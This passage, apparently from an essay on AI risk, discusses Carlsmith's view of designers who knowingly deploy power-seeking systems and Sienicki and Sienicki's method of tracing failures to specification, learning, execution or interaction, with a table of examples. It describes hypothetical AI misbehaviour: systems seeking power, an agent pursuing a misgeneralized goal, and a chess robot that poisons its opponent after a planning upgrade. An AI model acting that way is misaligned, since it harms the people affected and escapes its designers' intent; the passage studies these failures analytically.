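The developer is not always incompetent either. Carlsmith considers designers who think their system will probably seek power and deploy it anyway. He counts the result as unintended, though they foresaw it. Such designers may understand the risk very well and take it because they expect to profit or fear that a competitor will go first, in which case more skill would not change their decision.

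### Tracing a failure to its source

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend tracing each failure to the specification, to learning, to execution or to an interaction between them, instead of automatically blaming the objective. Cases from earlier in the argument show how the answers differ:

| Source of the failure | Example | Effect of more skill in pursuing the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The thermostat with its dial at 16 | Holds the wrong temperature more steadily |
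| Learning | The agent that ran past the coin | Reaches the end of the level more reliably |
| Execution | The heater that was too weak | Warms the room |
| Interaction | The chess robot that drugs its opponent | Finds more harmful ways to win |

Tracing a failure to training does not show whether it was incompetence, because training can give a system the wrong goal or fail to teach it a skill. An agent that aims for the coin but never learned to jump would have the second kind of fault, which more skill would fix.

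A correct diagnosis is only part of an argument for catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki say that one must also explain how the system came to have such large effects and why the safeguards did not contain them. They do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

Failures that come from an interaction between a system's objective and its capability are the easiest to misdiagnose. The chess robot's objective left out the opponent's safety, but this did no harm while the robot could only choose moves. If the robot poisoned the opponent's tea after an upgrade to its planning, the upgrade would look like the cause, since nothing else had changed. Restoring the old version would stop the poisoning, but the objective would be just as dangerous at the next upgrade.
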